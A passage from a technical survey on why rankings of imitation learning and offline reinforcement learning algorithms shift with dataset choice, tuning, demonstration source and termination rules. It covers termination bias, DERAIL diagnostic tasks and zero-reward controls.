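JumpStart's 57 continuous datasets are far more than most papers use. To see what a smaller suite would have shown, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. They counted the subsets in which an algorithm other than ACT came first by both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
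|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate falls to about 10%. The count excludes subsets in which the winner differed between the two measures, so ACT did not necessarily win the other 75% of the subsets of ten.

Omi and colleagues then searched the 8,000 subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. ACT wins by a clear margin on one subset of 12 datasets, DT on one of 10 and BCQ on another of 12. The original Decision Transformer paper used about as many datasets for its continuous tasks. Someone who wanted a particular winner could therefore find a respectable-looking suite to produce it. The percentages above are more worrying because they apply even to suites chosen without bad intent. A team that picked ten of these datasets at random would get a different winner about a quarter of the time.

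These percentages probably understate the problem for suites that different teams build separately, because every subset shares its datasets with the full suite. Suppose two algorithms are equally good across all the datasets anyone might have collected, so that chance decides which one leads on these 57. A separate suite would give the same order half the time. For a plain average, the correlation between the lead on a random subset of 20 and the lead on all 57 is √(20/57), or 0.59, so the subset would give the same order about 70% of the time if the averages follow a normal distribution.

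The same caution applies to *RoboColosseum* (2026), which ranks robot policies by head-to-head trials on physical robots. Rankings from random subsets of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on the order of about 90% of policy pairs, and those from subsets of about 4,800 agreed on 95%. Halving the disagreement therefore took about four times as much data, as expected from sampling error. Even then, different subsets of the same size could give noticeably different rankings.

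Nobody has worked out how many datasets a stable ranking of imitation learning algorithms would need. In anomaly detection, where algorithms look for unusual records in a dataset, Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, estimate that a comparatively reliable ranking needs about 200 datasets. They also found that each extra dataset helps less, because other sources of uncertainty remain. That number may not apply to robots and games, but it is well above the 10 to 30 datasets usual in offline policy learning.

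### How tuning changes the order

Omi and colleagues also ran the official code for five of the algorithms on 49 of the continuous datasets, using the hyperparameters that the original papers recommend or report for the most similar dataset. BCQ ranked above IQL in this comparison, but below it by both measures with the tuned JumpStart versions. Tuning may not explain the whole change, because the tuned versions also use different code.

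For each of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings with how much they varied between seeds. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of cases, and in 83% after outlying settings were removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running one arbitrary setting with many seeds therefore gives a precise estimate of how that setting performs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of setting, which is usually larger.

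On the continuous tasks, 25 to 50 trials usually produced most of the available improvement in score. The ranking took longer to settle, as one would expect if the leading methods have similar scores. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials, although the best scores kept rising.

Few teams have the resources to run even 25 trials for every algorithm on every dataset, and many use a software library's default settings. Across 25 held-out environments, the defaults in d3rlpy, a popular library, gave an interquartile mean of 0.47, while full tuning gave 0.93. Omi and colleagues also built new defaults from settings that had worked well on other environments, and these reached 0.70 with no tuning on the target environment. The difference between 0.47 and 0.93 is far larger than the differences between the leading methods on MuJoCo, so comparing a tuned new method with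 untuned older ones shows little about the methods.

The ranking can also depend on how many test episodes are available for choosing among trained policies. Jackson and colleagues simulated this choice with different test budgets. ReBRAC was the best algorithm at some budget on five of their nine datasets and IQL on four, but no algorithm did well on all nine. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) reports that behavioural cloning is often the better choice when the budget is small. A method that needs many tests to find good settings can therefore rank first in a research paper but be a poor choice for a robot on which every test is slow or risky.

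### How the source of the demonstrations changes the order

Omi and colleagues also divided the 57 continuous datasets into five groups by expert source and ranked the algorithms in each. ACT came first on data from people and on data from a planner combined with a trained agent, DT on data from cloned policies, IQL on data from trained agents and BCQ on scripted data. The average τ between the rankings from two sources was 0.17 by the interquartile mean and 0.16 by the optimality gap. For random groups of the same sizes it was 0.26, which suggests that rankings agree less between expert sources than between random groups of datasets.

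However, the difference is small, about two of the 45 pairs in a ranking of ten algorithms. Individual values of τ ranged from −0.16 to 0.60, but values for unrelated rankings of ten algorithms also vary around 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Four of the five groups contain only four to eight datasets each, and the ten comparisons are not independent because they all come from the same five rankings. There is stronger evidence that groups this small give quite different rankings, regardless of how the datasets are grouped.

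A more serious problem is that data from different sources mostly come from different tasks. All eight scripted datasets are from PointMaze, and all six that combine a planner with a trained agent are from AntMaze. The cloned data are all from the simulated hand. The seven human datasets cover the hand and the kitchen, and 28 of the 32 datasets from trained agents are from MuJoCo. BCQ leads on scripted data and ACT on data from a planner and a trained agent, but the averages cannot show whether this is due to the source or to the difference between steering a ball and making a robot walk.

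The Adroit tasks can, because each of them comes with three kinds of data. The clearest example is opening a door:

| Source of the door data | DT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agents | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Mix of source recordings and a cloned policy | 1.23 | 0.06 |
| People | 0.04 | 0.52 |

The task is the same in every row, yet DT wins by a wide margin with one dataset and ACT with another. The differences are smaller in the other hand-manipulation tasks. When the hand has to turn a pen, the two methods are level on the cloned data and ACT is slightly ahead on the human data. When the hand has to move an object to a target, neither method makes meaningful progress with human data. The human datasets also contain only 25 demonstrations each, so the amount of data may matter as well as who produced it.

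Mandlekar and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal in 2021, when they collected RoboMimic. They tested six algorithms on a task in which a robot arm moves a can from one bin to another. BC-RNN is behavioural cloning with a memory of earlier observations, and HBC and IRIS also take the course of events over several steps into account. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Algorithm | Trained agents | One skilled person | Six people of mixed skill |
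|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 75.3 | 88.7 | 62.7 |
| BC-RNN | 68.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BC | 64.7 | 95.3 | 86.0 |
| IRIS | 48.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| HBC | 40.7 | 100.0 | 91.3 |
| CQL | 1.3 | 38.0 | 22.0 |

BCQ ranks first with data from trained agents and second from last with data from people. By these figures, the ranking with data from trained agents has a τ of 0 with the skilled person's data and 0.2 with the six people's. The two rankings with human data have a τ of 0.8. In this comparison, which covers only a few tasks and six algorithms, changing the task affects the ranking less than switching from machine to human data does. With data from the six people, τ between the rankings for the can and for a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, is also 0.8. With data from trained agents, τ between the rankings for the can and for lifting a cube is 0.47.

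Another difference is that the machine data mix good and bad attempts, because Mandlekar and colleagues recorded agents at several stages of training. But mixed quality alone does not seem to explain BCQ's fall. BCQ also did worse than plain cloning on all 13 of the smaller human datasets they tested, including some from the least skilled operators and one in which a single person deliberately failed half the time. They suggest that people do not act only on what they see at the moment, which favours methods with a memory. That would explain BC-RNN's success, but not plain cloning's lead over BCQ, since plain cloning has no memory either. Quantity remains a possible cause, because the machine dataset for the can task has 3,900 recordings and the human ones have 200 or 300. The ranking clearly changed with the data while the task stayed the same, but it is less certain how much of that change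 came from having people as demonstrators.

Rankings in adversarial imitation also depend on the demonstrations. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), researchers at Google trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices. Two of their ten tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, had human demonstrations, and another two were the same tasks with demonstrations from trained agents. Among the formulas for turning the discriminator's output D into a reward, AIRL's, ln D − ln(1 − D), worked best with demonstrations from trained agents, while GAIL's, −ln(1 − D), worked best with human demonstrations.

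The Google team suggest a mathematical reason. With a perfect discriminator, AIRL's reward trains the policy to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's behaviour, which is infinite if the policy visits any state that the expert never visits. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2. If a simulated hand cannot reproduce a person's behaviour exactly, a limited penalty for the mismatch may be easier to learn from. The ranking of techniques for preventing discriminator overfitting also changed. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was among the best on every task except the two with human data, where a method called PUGAIL did better.

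Some of this may come from how people recorded the demonstrations. They could take as long as they liked and stop when they thought the task was done, whereas the agents always had 200 steps. Some people may have stopped before the door was fully open, and a fully open door scores highest. The Google team warns against drawing general conclusions from two tasks. Still, the result fits with RoboMimic's, and both are reasons not to rely on a ranking based on trained agents' demonstrations when people will give the demonstrations.

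### Predicting the order on a new task

Omi and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the problem of overlapping datasets. They held out every dataset from one family of environments, ranked the algorithms by their average score on the rest, and compared that ranking with the actual order on the held-out datasets. They did this for each of 30 families. The average τ was 0.32, which means the general ranking put about two thirds of the pairs of algorithms in the right order. The best algorithm was in the general ranking's top three on 47% of the datasets, compared with the 30% expected from picking three of the ten algorithms at random.

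They then trained a model to predict the order from a description of the dataset, such as its expert source, average episode length and number of values per observation. This raised τ to 0.40 and put the true winner in the top three on 63% of the datasets. A user who tried all three recommended algorithms would have scored on average 0.03 normalised points below the true winner, compared with 0.09 using the general ranking. Expert source and episode length were the most useful features, although source is partly a proxy for task type, as it is in the group averages.

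In a harder test, Omi and colleagues took the 25 datasets that did not come purely from trained agents and predicted how the algorithms would rank on each, without using any data from the same kind of source. The model's top three included the best algorithm on 64% of the datasets. The general ranking's top three included it on 32%, hardly better than a random choice. Twenty-five datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but this evidence suggests that a general ranking is a poor way to choose an algorithm for a new kind of demonstration.

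## How code, tuning and rules for ending an episode change the ranking

A ranking can also change when the tasks and demonstrations stay the same. An algorithm such as GAIL has several implementations, which differ in their reward formulas, default settings and ways of handling the end of an episode. If one of these differences decides which algorithm wins, the ranking reflects how the algorithms were implemented rather than their underlying methods of learning from demonstrations.

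### How the sign of a reward changes the length of an episode

Suppose an episode can last ten steps, but the agent can end it after two. If GAIL's discriminator has learned nothing and its output D is 0.5 for every state-action pair, the agent should have no reason to prefer one behaviour to another. But D lies between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − D) is always positive and ln D is always negative. The totals, without discounting, are:

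| Reward formula | Reward per step | Total for staying ten steps | Total for stopping after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 0.69 | 6.93 | 1.39 |
| ln D | −0.69 | −6.93 | −1.39 |

When an episode ends, the program stops adding up rewards, which amounts to a reward of 0 for every remaining step. An agent that maximizes its total reward therefore learns to prolong the episode under −ln(1 − D), which is always positive, and to end it early under ln D, which is always negative. This effect is called termination bias. Training the discriminator D changes the size of the rewards but never their sign.

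AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is 0 when D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour is the expert's, is 0.5. It is positive above that and negative below. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert, so D is low. If D is 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, which adds up to −22 over ten steps but only −4.4 over two. The agent may therefore learn to end the episode early before it learns to imitate the expert.

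Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, diagnosed the problem with a three-state example. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal. The expert never steps back, so an ideal discriminator gives that step a D of 0 and the learner earns nothing for it. But the learner is rewarded twice for going from 1 to 2. With a reward of −ln(1 − D) and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the direct route 1.78.

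On many standard tasks the bias is easy to miss because it helps the agent. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends when it falls, so an agent that earns a positive reward at every step learns to stay upright. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. It reached a return of about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's and higher than behavioural cloning's.

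They fix this by having the discriminator also score the time after an episode ends. The agent then enters an absorbing state, which it cannot leave, and the discriminator scores that state like any other. In the ten-step example, an agent that stops after two steps now receives 0.69 for each of the other eight, so its total is the same as that of an agent that stays. If the learner spends more time in the absorbing state than the expert does, D falls there and stopping early earns less reward.

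Kostrikov and colleagues tried this on two tasks in which a simulated arm has to reach or push a block as quickly as possible. With −ln(1 − D) and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it quickly learned to imitate them once the remedy was applied. A practical drawback, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), is that the method turns a task of limited length into an endless one and needs extra code around each environment.

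The large Google study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, shows that using an absorbing state can decide how the reward formulas rank. In five of its ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones usually mean better behaviour. Without an absorbing state, −ln(1 − D) did much better on these five tasks than AIRL's formula or ln D. With one, its lead disappeared. Much of that lead had come from rewarding survival, so the results without an absorbing state overstated how well −ln(1 − D) imitates.

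### What DERAIL's small tasks reveal

Freire, Gleave and their co-authors built DERAIL to expose faults of this kind. They designed its tasks by three principles. Isolation means each task tests one thing, so a failure points to a cause. Parsimony means tasks are as simple as possible, so they run fast and can be repeated many times. Coverage means the suite tests a wide range of abilities.

| Task | What the agent should do | What the task tests |
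|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take the long, safe route | Handling of chance outcomes |
| EarlyTerm+ | Keep going, since every step earns 1 | Bias toward stopping |
| EarlyTerm− | Stop early, since every step costs 1 | Bias toward continuing |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid and stay there, ignoring 20 random numbers in the observation | Robustness to noise |
| Branching | Make ten correct choices in a row | Exploration |
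| Parabola | Follow a randomly drawn curve | Continuous actions |
| LargestSum | Pick the half of 50 numbers with the larger sum | Many inputs |
| InitShift | Act well from a start the expert never used | Changed starting point |
| ProcGoal | Walk to a nearby goal in a very large grid | Generalising to new positions |
| Sort | Sort four numbers by swapping pairs | Learning a procedure |

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm with 15 seeds and 500,000 steps per run. They did no tuning and left most settings at their defaults, so a low score on one of these tasks may reflect a poor default rather than a weakness in the algorithm. Poor defaults explain termination bias less well, because no learning rate can change the sign of the reward −ln(1 − D).

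In the two EarlyTerm tasks, as in the example above, an episode lasts up to ten steps, and the agent can leave after two. Freire and colleagues tested three public implementations of GAIL. The versions from the *imitation* and Stable Baselines libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The version by Justin Fu, one of AIRL's inventors, did the reverse. A researcher who compared a new method with GAIL only on EarlyTerm+ would therefore find that GAIL matched the expert or did worse than random, depending on the implementation.

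Implementations of AIRL differed too. On Parabola, the *imitation* version came close to the expert, while Fu's did worse than a random policy. On ProcGoal, Fu's version did better than the *imitation* version with the same kind of reward. Neither implementation was better on both tasks, so replacing one with the other could move AIRL up on some suites and down on others.

Some failures come from the algorithm itself. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning does badly on RiskyPath because it assumes the demonstrator can control the outcome of each action, which makes the gamble look like a quick way to the goal. A later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, treats chance correctly and does well.

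Preference learning, the method of Christiano and colleagues, has trouble with both EarlyTerm tasks because its comparisons provide no information about the reward. The program compares clips of equal length using the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends on each clip's total reward. Every step has the same reward, so the totals are always equal. Whether the agent learns to stay or to leave therefore depends on the random initial weights of its reward network, and scores ranged from random to expert level across seeds. Such comparisons cannot detect a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant can reverse the best behaviour when episodes vary in length.

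Branching and InitShift put preference learning at opposite ends of the ranking. In Branching, the agent faces ten choices with two options each, and one wrong choice leads to a dead end with no reward. A random agent reaches the goal about once in 1,024 episodes. A method that learns from demonstrations only has to copy the expert's path, but a preference learner must find the goal by itself several times before it can learn from comparisons that the goal is valuable. It also trains on its own current estimate of the reward. If that estimate is low for a goal it has rarely seen, training steers it away from the goal, and it produces even fewer clips that could correct the mistake.

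InitShift is a small tree with a left and a right branch at each fork. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice, to the best leaf, which is worth 2. The learner starts one step down on the left side, where going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. The demonstrations never visit this part of the tree and contain only moves to the right. Algorithms that learn to value actions as well as states therefore go right and do worse than random, while those that value states alone score about as well as random. Preference learning was the only method that succeeded. It compares episodes that the learner itself produced, and the better leaf wins those comparisons. (Freire and colleagues used the true reward to make the comparisons, so this result assumes a judge who never errs.)

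### One robot in two suites

Rules for ending an episode can matter even when the algorithm receives the true reward. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) tested ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on two versions of Hopper that use the same physics simulator. The Gym version gives a bonus for every step the robot stays healthy and ends the episode when it falls over. The DeepMind Control Suite version always runs for 1,000 steps and keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1, and its robot has an extra joint.

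SAC learns only from steps it has taken. MBPO, a model-based version of SAC, also trains on predicted steps. ALM is model-based too, but makes its predictions in a compressed representation of the observations. Voelcker and colleagues ran each algorithm with 30 seeds on the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper, using the same settings on both. On the Gym version, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the DeepMind version, SAC struggled but learned something, while MBPO and ALM earned no reward.

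Voelcker and colleagues removed early termination from the Gym version and changed nothing else. MBPO then did worse, but SAC and ALM scored about as well as before. The rule for ending episodes may therefore explain part of MBPO's fall, but it does not explain ALM's. The robot's body and the reward also differ between the versions. Settings are another possible cause, since all the algorithms came with settings developed on Gym. Moderate tuning by Voelcker and colleagues did not restore the performance of MBPO or ALM, but their search was less thorough than the one with which Omi and colleagues reversed the ranking of BCQ and IQL.

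The reversal extends beyond Hopper. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) compared MBPO with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO did better overall on Gym and worse overall on the DeepMind suite, where it never improved on a random policy in six of the tasks. MBPO without its predicted steps is SAC, so with the same settings those steps must have caused the failure. The model's prediction error settled below 25% on all six Gym tasks, but above 100% on the DeepMind hopper tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried several remedies, but none consistently closed the gap. About 1,000 papers had cited MBPO by then, but they found only two that reported testing it on the DeepMind suite. Computing time may be one reason, since they estimate that running six of these tasks with the original code would take more than 100 days on one graphics processor.

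Voelcker and colleagues also tested DIAYN, an algorithm that receives no reward and tries to learn a set of distinct skills. In the original experiments, on the Gym version, it had produced a variety of dynamic movements. On the DeepMind version, the robot moved straight into one of several contorted poses and stayed there. Motionless poses are easy to tell apart, and DIAYN's objective requires only that skills be distinguishable. The movement in the original experiments was partly a result of ending the episode when the robot fell, rather than of the algorithm alone.

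### Tuning when the reward is hidden

Papers on imitation learning usually choose hyperparameters by the true reward, which the algorithm is supposed not to know. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) argue that anyone who had this reward could train an agent on it directly instead of imitating. They tested ways to choose hyperparameters without it on five Gym running tasks and four tasks for a simulated hand. They used three methods: behavioural cloning, an adversarial method similar to GAIL, and PWIL, which rewards the learner for keeping its states and actions close to the expert's. They tried 100 settings with five seeds for each method and task.

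They then simulated a user who cannot see the reward. They drew 25 of the 100 settings at random, chose the policy that scored best on a substitute measure and looked up its true return. The best substitute was state divergence, the distance between the states the learner visits and the states in the demonstrations. Using it to choose both the algorithm and its settings gave returns close to the demonstrator's on both suites.

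On the hand tasks, however, each of the three methods scored much lower when tuned with a substitute measure than with the true reward. Published scores that rely on the true reward can therefore greatly overstate what a user would get. Some substitutes also favour one algorithm. Selecting by error in predicting the expert's actions tends to favour behavioural cloning, because cloning trains on that error. The learned reward is a poor guide for the adversarial method, because it keeps changing during training and may give the same behaviour different scores in two runs.

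A user could also tune on a task whose reward is known and carry the settings over. The next table gives normalised scores on two test tasks, first with settings chosen on the test task itself and then with settings chosen on Hopper:

| Test task | Settings chosen on | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial method | PWIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged runner) | Ant | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Ant (four-legged runner) | Hopper | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
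| Opening a door | Door | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Opening a door | Hopper | 1.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

When settings are borrowed from Hopper instead of tuned on the test reward, cloning goes from last place to first on Ant, and only one of three methods that had looked equally good on the door task still works. Hopper is an especially bad source of settings for the adversarial method, which scored 0.98 on the door task and 0.63 on Ant with settings chosen on a harder hand task, moving an object to a target. But cloning generally lost less from borrowed settings, so tuning on the test reward hides one of its main advantages.

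*A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) still chose most settings by the highest average reward reached at any of ten points in training. *RACE* (2026) addresses how to choose among saved robot policies without running them, which remains a research problem.

The way experimenters prepare demonstrations can also favour one method. Many papers keep only every 20th step, as Ho and Ermon did when they introduced GAIL. Kostrikov and colleagues did the same, and explain that the purpose is to make the task harder, because cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. Hussenot and colleagues kept every step because they saw little practical reason to discard data. Part of GAIL's early reputation for beating cloning therefore comes from discarding data, which few users would choose to do.

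Settings also interact, so tuning them one at a time can mislead. In the Google study, rescaling the observations often changed scores more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did, raising them on some tasks and lowering them on others. PUGAIL, a remedy for overfitting, did best when the discriminator's learning rate was at least 100 times lower than the agent's, so a comparison at one common learning rate would have made it look worse than it is.

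Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tried to make the comparison fair by putting seven algorithms in one code base and giving each the same tuning budget of 20 trials per task. GMMIL rewards the learner for similarity to the demonstrations by a fixed formula, without a discriminator. FAIRL is an adversarial method with another reward formula, and RED and DRIL derive a fixed reward from the demonstrations before the agent starts to learn. The average returns over five seeds were:

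| Algorithm | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| DRIL | 414 | −1,416 | 762 | 591 |
| RED | 403 | −1,374 | 641 | 548 |
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |

Equal tuning did not produce a stable order of algorithms, even across four similar robots. GMMIL is first or second on every task, while cloning is first on two tasks, second on one and last on the fourth. The order of the others changes from task to task, and Kendall's τ between the rankings on two tasks averages only 0.17. Chance accounts for some of this, since GMMIL's return on HalfCheetah varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 546.

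Conventions still influenced Arulkumaran and Lillrank's results. They replaced GAIL's reward formula with AIRL's because of termination bias, but left out the absorbing state. GAIL's return on Hopper was 13, while the demonstrations averaged 1,078. A return that low would be expected from a robot that falls almost at once. AIRL's formula can encourage such falls early in training, though Arulkumaran and Lillrank did not test this explanation. They also tuned every method on the true return, so their table does not show which method a user without a reward function should pick.

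### Diagnostic tasks or rankings

Because so many things influence a ranking, one could argue for replacing rankings with each program's results on narrow tests. For example, programs with opposite termination biases each pass one EarlyTerm task and fail the other. Averaging the two results could give both programs similar, middling scores and hide the bias, which is visible in the separate results. The absorbing state is a known remedy for this bias.

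Freire and colleagues also used their tasks to improve preference learning. They suspected that the clips varied too little because the agent's behaviour became uniform too early. They tried slowing down the policy's learning, making a tenth of the actions random while recording clips, and adding a bonus for unusual behaviour. All three changes raised the return on Branching, but the bonus version did poorly on Parabola and ProcGoal, probably because it explored too much. A single score from a large suite would have combined the gain and the loss.

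But someone with a robot to train still has to choose an algorithm, and a list of passes and failures is not enough to decide. Preference learning fails on Branching and is the only method to succeed on InitShift, so its rank depends on which of these two tests matters more to the user, and many users will not know this in advance. It is also uncertain how well such small tasks predict performance on large ones. The coverage principle assumes that an algorithm which passes every test will probably do well in general, but Freire and colleagues did not check this against realistic tasks. They present DERAIL as a complement to realistic suites. Voelcker and colleagues also want to keep benchmarks, but they want researchers to study what each one represents and to justify the ones they choose.

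There is therefore a stronger case for running diagnostic tests before ranking algorithms than for replacing rankings. A program that fails EarlyTerm− should be fixed before it is compared with others on tasks where survival earns a high score. A user who can run candidate policies may not need a general ranking to make the final choice. When Hussenot and colleagues used state divergence on the task itself to choose the algorithm, the result was comparable to that of the best algorithm. This method requires training many policies and observing the full state, and their evidence comes only from simulated tasks with demonstrations from trained agents. Users who cannot run that many trials still depend on published rankings, and have good reason to ask how the experimenters ended episodes and chose settings.

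## Tasks on which the learned reward makes no difference

Readers of a published ranking of reward learning methods also need to know whether the learned rewards affected the scores. Experimenters usually judge a learned reward by training an agent on it and measuring the agent's return under the true reward. This works only on tasks where better rewards lead to better policies. If the agent does equally well with an accurate reward, a wrong one and a reward of zero, its score gives no information about the method that produced the reward.

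A ranking on an invalid task can still be perfectly repeatable. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight of

exp((R − V) / β),

where R is the return that followed the action, V is the return the algorithm expects from that state, and β is a hyperparameter. Suppose all the recordings are equally good, so the agent learns most by copying them evenly. Method A learns a roughly accurate reward with large values, and its errors put R − V at 2β for some actions and −2β for others. The weights are then 7.4 and 0.14, so the agent learns mainly from part of the data. Method B learns a meaningless reward with tiny values, which keeps all the weights between about 0.9 and 1.1. B could beat A with every new set of seeds, simply because its rewards are smaller.

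### The zero-reward control

Fu and colleagues designed D4RL for algorithms that see the recorded rewards, but researchers who study reward learning often reuse its datasets with the rewards hidden. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether these datasets suit that purpose. They replaced every reward in a dataset with zero, trained an offline algorithm on the result and measured its return under the true reward. They then did the same with every reward set to the dataset's average. Their measure of how much the true reward matters is

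degradation = 100% × max(T − B, 0) / (T − W),

where T is the return after training on the true reward. B and W are the best and worst returns among three alternatives: the average reward, the zero reward and a random policy. A degradation of 0% means that at least one of these did as well as the true reward. Shin and colleagues set the threshold for a useful task at 20%. They tried four algorithms and give these returns for AWR, averaged over three seeds:

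| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Ball in a medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Merging traffic, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
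| Hopper, medium data | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert data | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

The datasets on which the reward matters contain either random behaviour or behaviour aimed at many different goals. In the maze recordings, for example, the ball travels to randomly chosen places, so an agent that copies them has no reason to go to the target. With expert data, copying is enough. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those whose return exceeds the estimated value. If all rewards are zero, the return and the estimated value are both zero and every weight is 1, which makes AWR identical to behavioural cloning. A constant nonzero reward can even help, because AWR then favours longer recordings if the reward is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. The end of an episode therefore carries information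 about the task, as it does in termination bias.

Shin and colleagues also compared five ways of choosing which clips to show the judge, one random and four based on different measures of the reward model's uncertainty. They rescaled the returns so that a random policy gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100. In the medium maze, the average reward, a constant that contains no information about the task, scores −16, and the five methods score between 44 and 86. On a Hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert recordings, the average reward scores 99, and the five methods score between 81 and 90. The best of the five methods on the Hopper dataset came fourth in the maze.

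This warning has been public for years, since *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already reported the same test with zero and constant rewards.

### Why a wrong reward can produce good behaviour

Copying explains why an agent with no reward can match an expert's recordings, but some agents trained on wrong rewards do much better than their data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain this in four steps:

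1. The recordings cover only some states and actions, and an offline algorithm cannot try the others. Many algorithms are therefore pessimistic, which means they assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly.
2. A bad outcome late in an episode lowers the estimated value of every earlier action that leads to it. The agent therefore learns to stay in familiar situations for the whole episode, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this the survival instinct.
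3. The data are often biased in a helpful direction. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings show robots that hop well.
4. To stay in familiar situations for a long time, the agent has to behave as in the long recordings, so it learns to hop well.

This can work even if the sign of the true reward is reversed. If the agent gets −1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying in familiar situations forever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Staying is still the better choice if the algorithm assumes that leaving leads to a total of −200.

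Li and colleagues prove a general version. A pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the given reward using only actions that appear in the data. If every good solution to that problem is also nearly optimal under the true reward, the algorithm learns a nearly optimal policy even from the wrong reward. The proof assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do, and it does not account for the difficulty of finding the solution in practice.

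To test the idea, they trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets, 15 robot-arm tasks from a suite called Meta-World and a set of safety tasks. On the D4RL and Meta-World data they used the true reward and three wrong ones: zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the negative of the true reward. The next table gives normalised D4RL scores for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, averaged over ten seeds:

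| Dataset | Behavioural cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

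On the medium Hopper data, agents trained with either wrong reward outperformed the agent trained with the true one. The zero-reward agent almost always reached the 1,000-step episode limit, while the true-reward agent averaged 808 steps and behavioural cloning 541. The reward matters more on HalfCheetah, where all recordings have the same length, so length carries no information about performance. It also matters more on the medium-replay data, which come from many stages of an agent's training and offer many ways to stay in familiar situations, some of them poor.

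### Validity also depends on the algorithm

By Shin and colleagues' measure, which used AWR, the true reward adds little on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, where degradation is 11.4%. With ATAC, however, replacing the true reward with zero halves the score. AWR's return with the true reward was only 670, a normalised score of about 8 by D4RL's reference returns, compared with 91.5 for ATAC. A zero-reward control can show how useful a good reward is only if the algorithm performs well with the true reward, and a result from one offline algorithm may not apply to another.

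The control can also change more than the reward. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they deleted the steps in which the robot falls, because falling would otherwise count as familiar behaviour. This deletion does not explain ATAC's result on the medium Hopper data, where ATAC scored 88.1 with the true reward and the same deletion, below its 94.0 with the zero reward. But for CQL on the medium Walker2d data, the deletion alone lowered the score with the true reward from 81.4 to 2.1, so CQL's score of 2.0 with the zero reward is not strong evidence that the reward matters.

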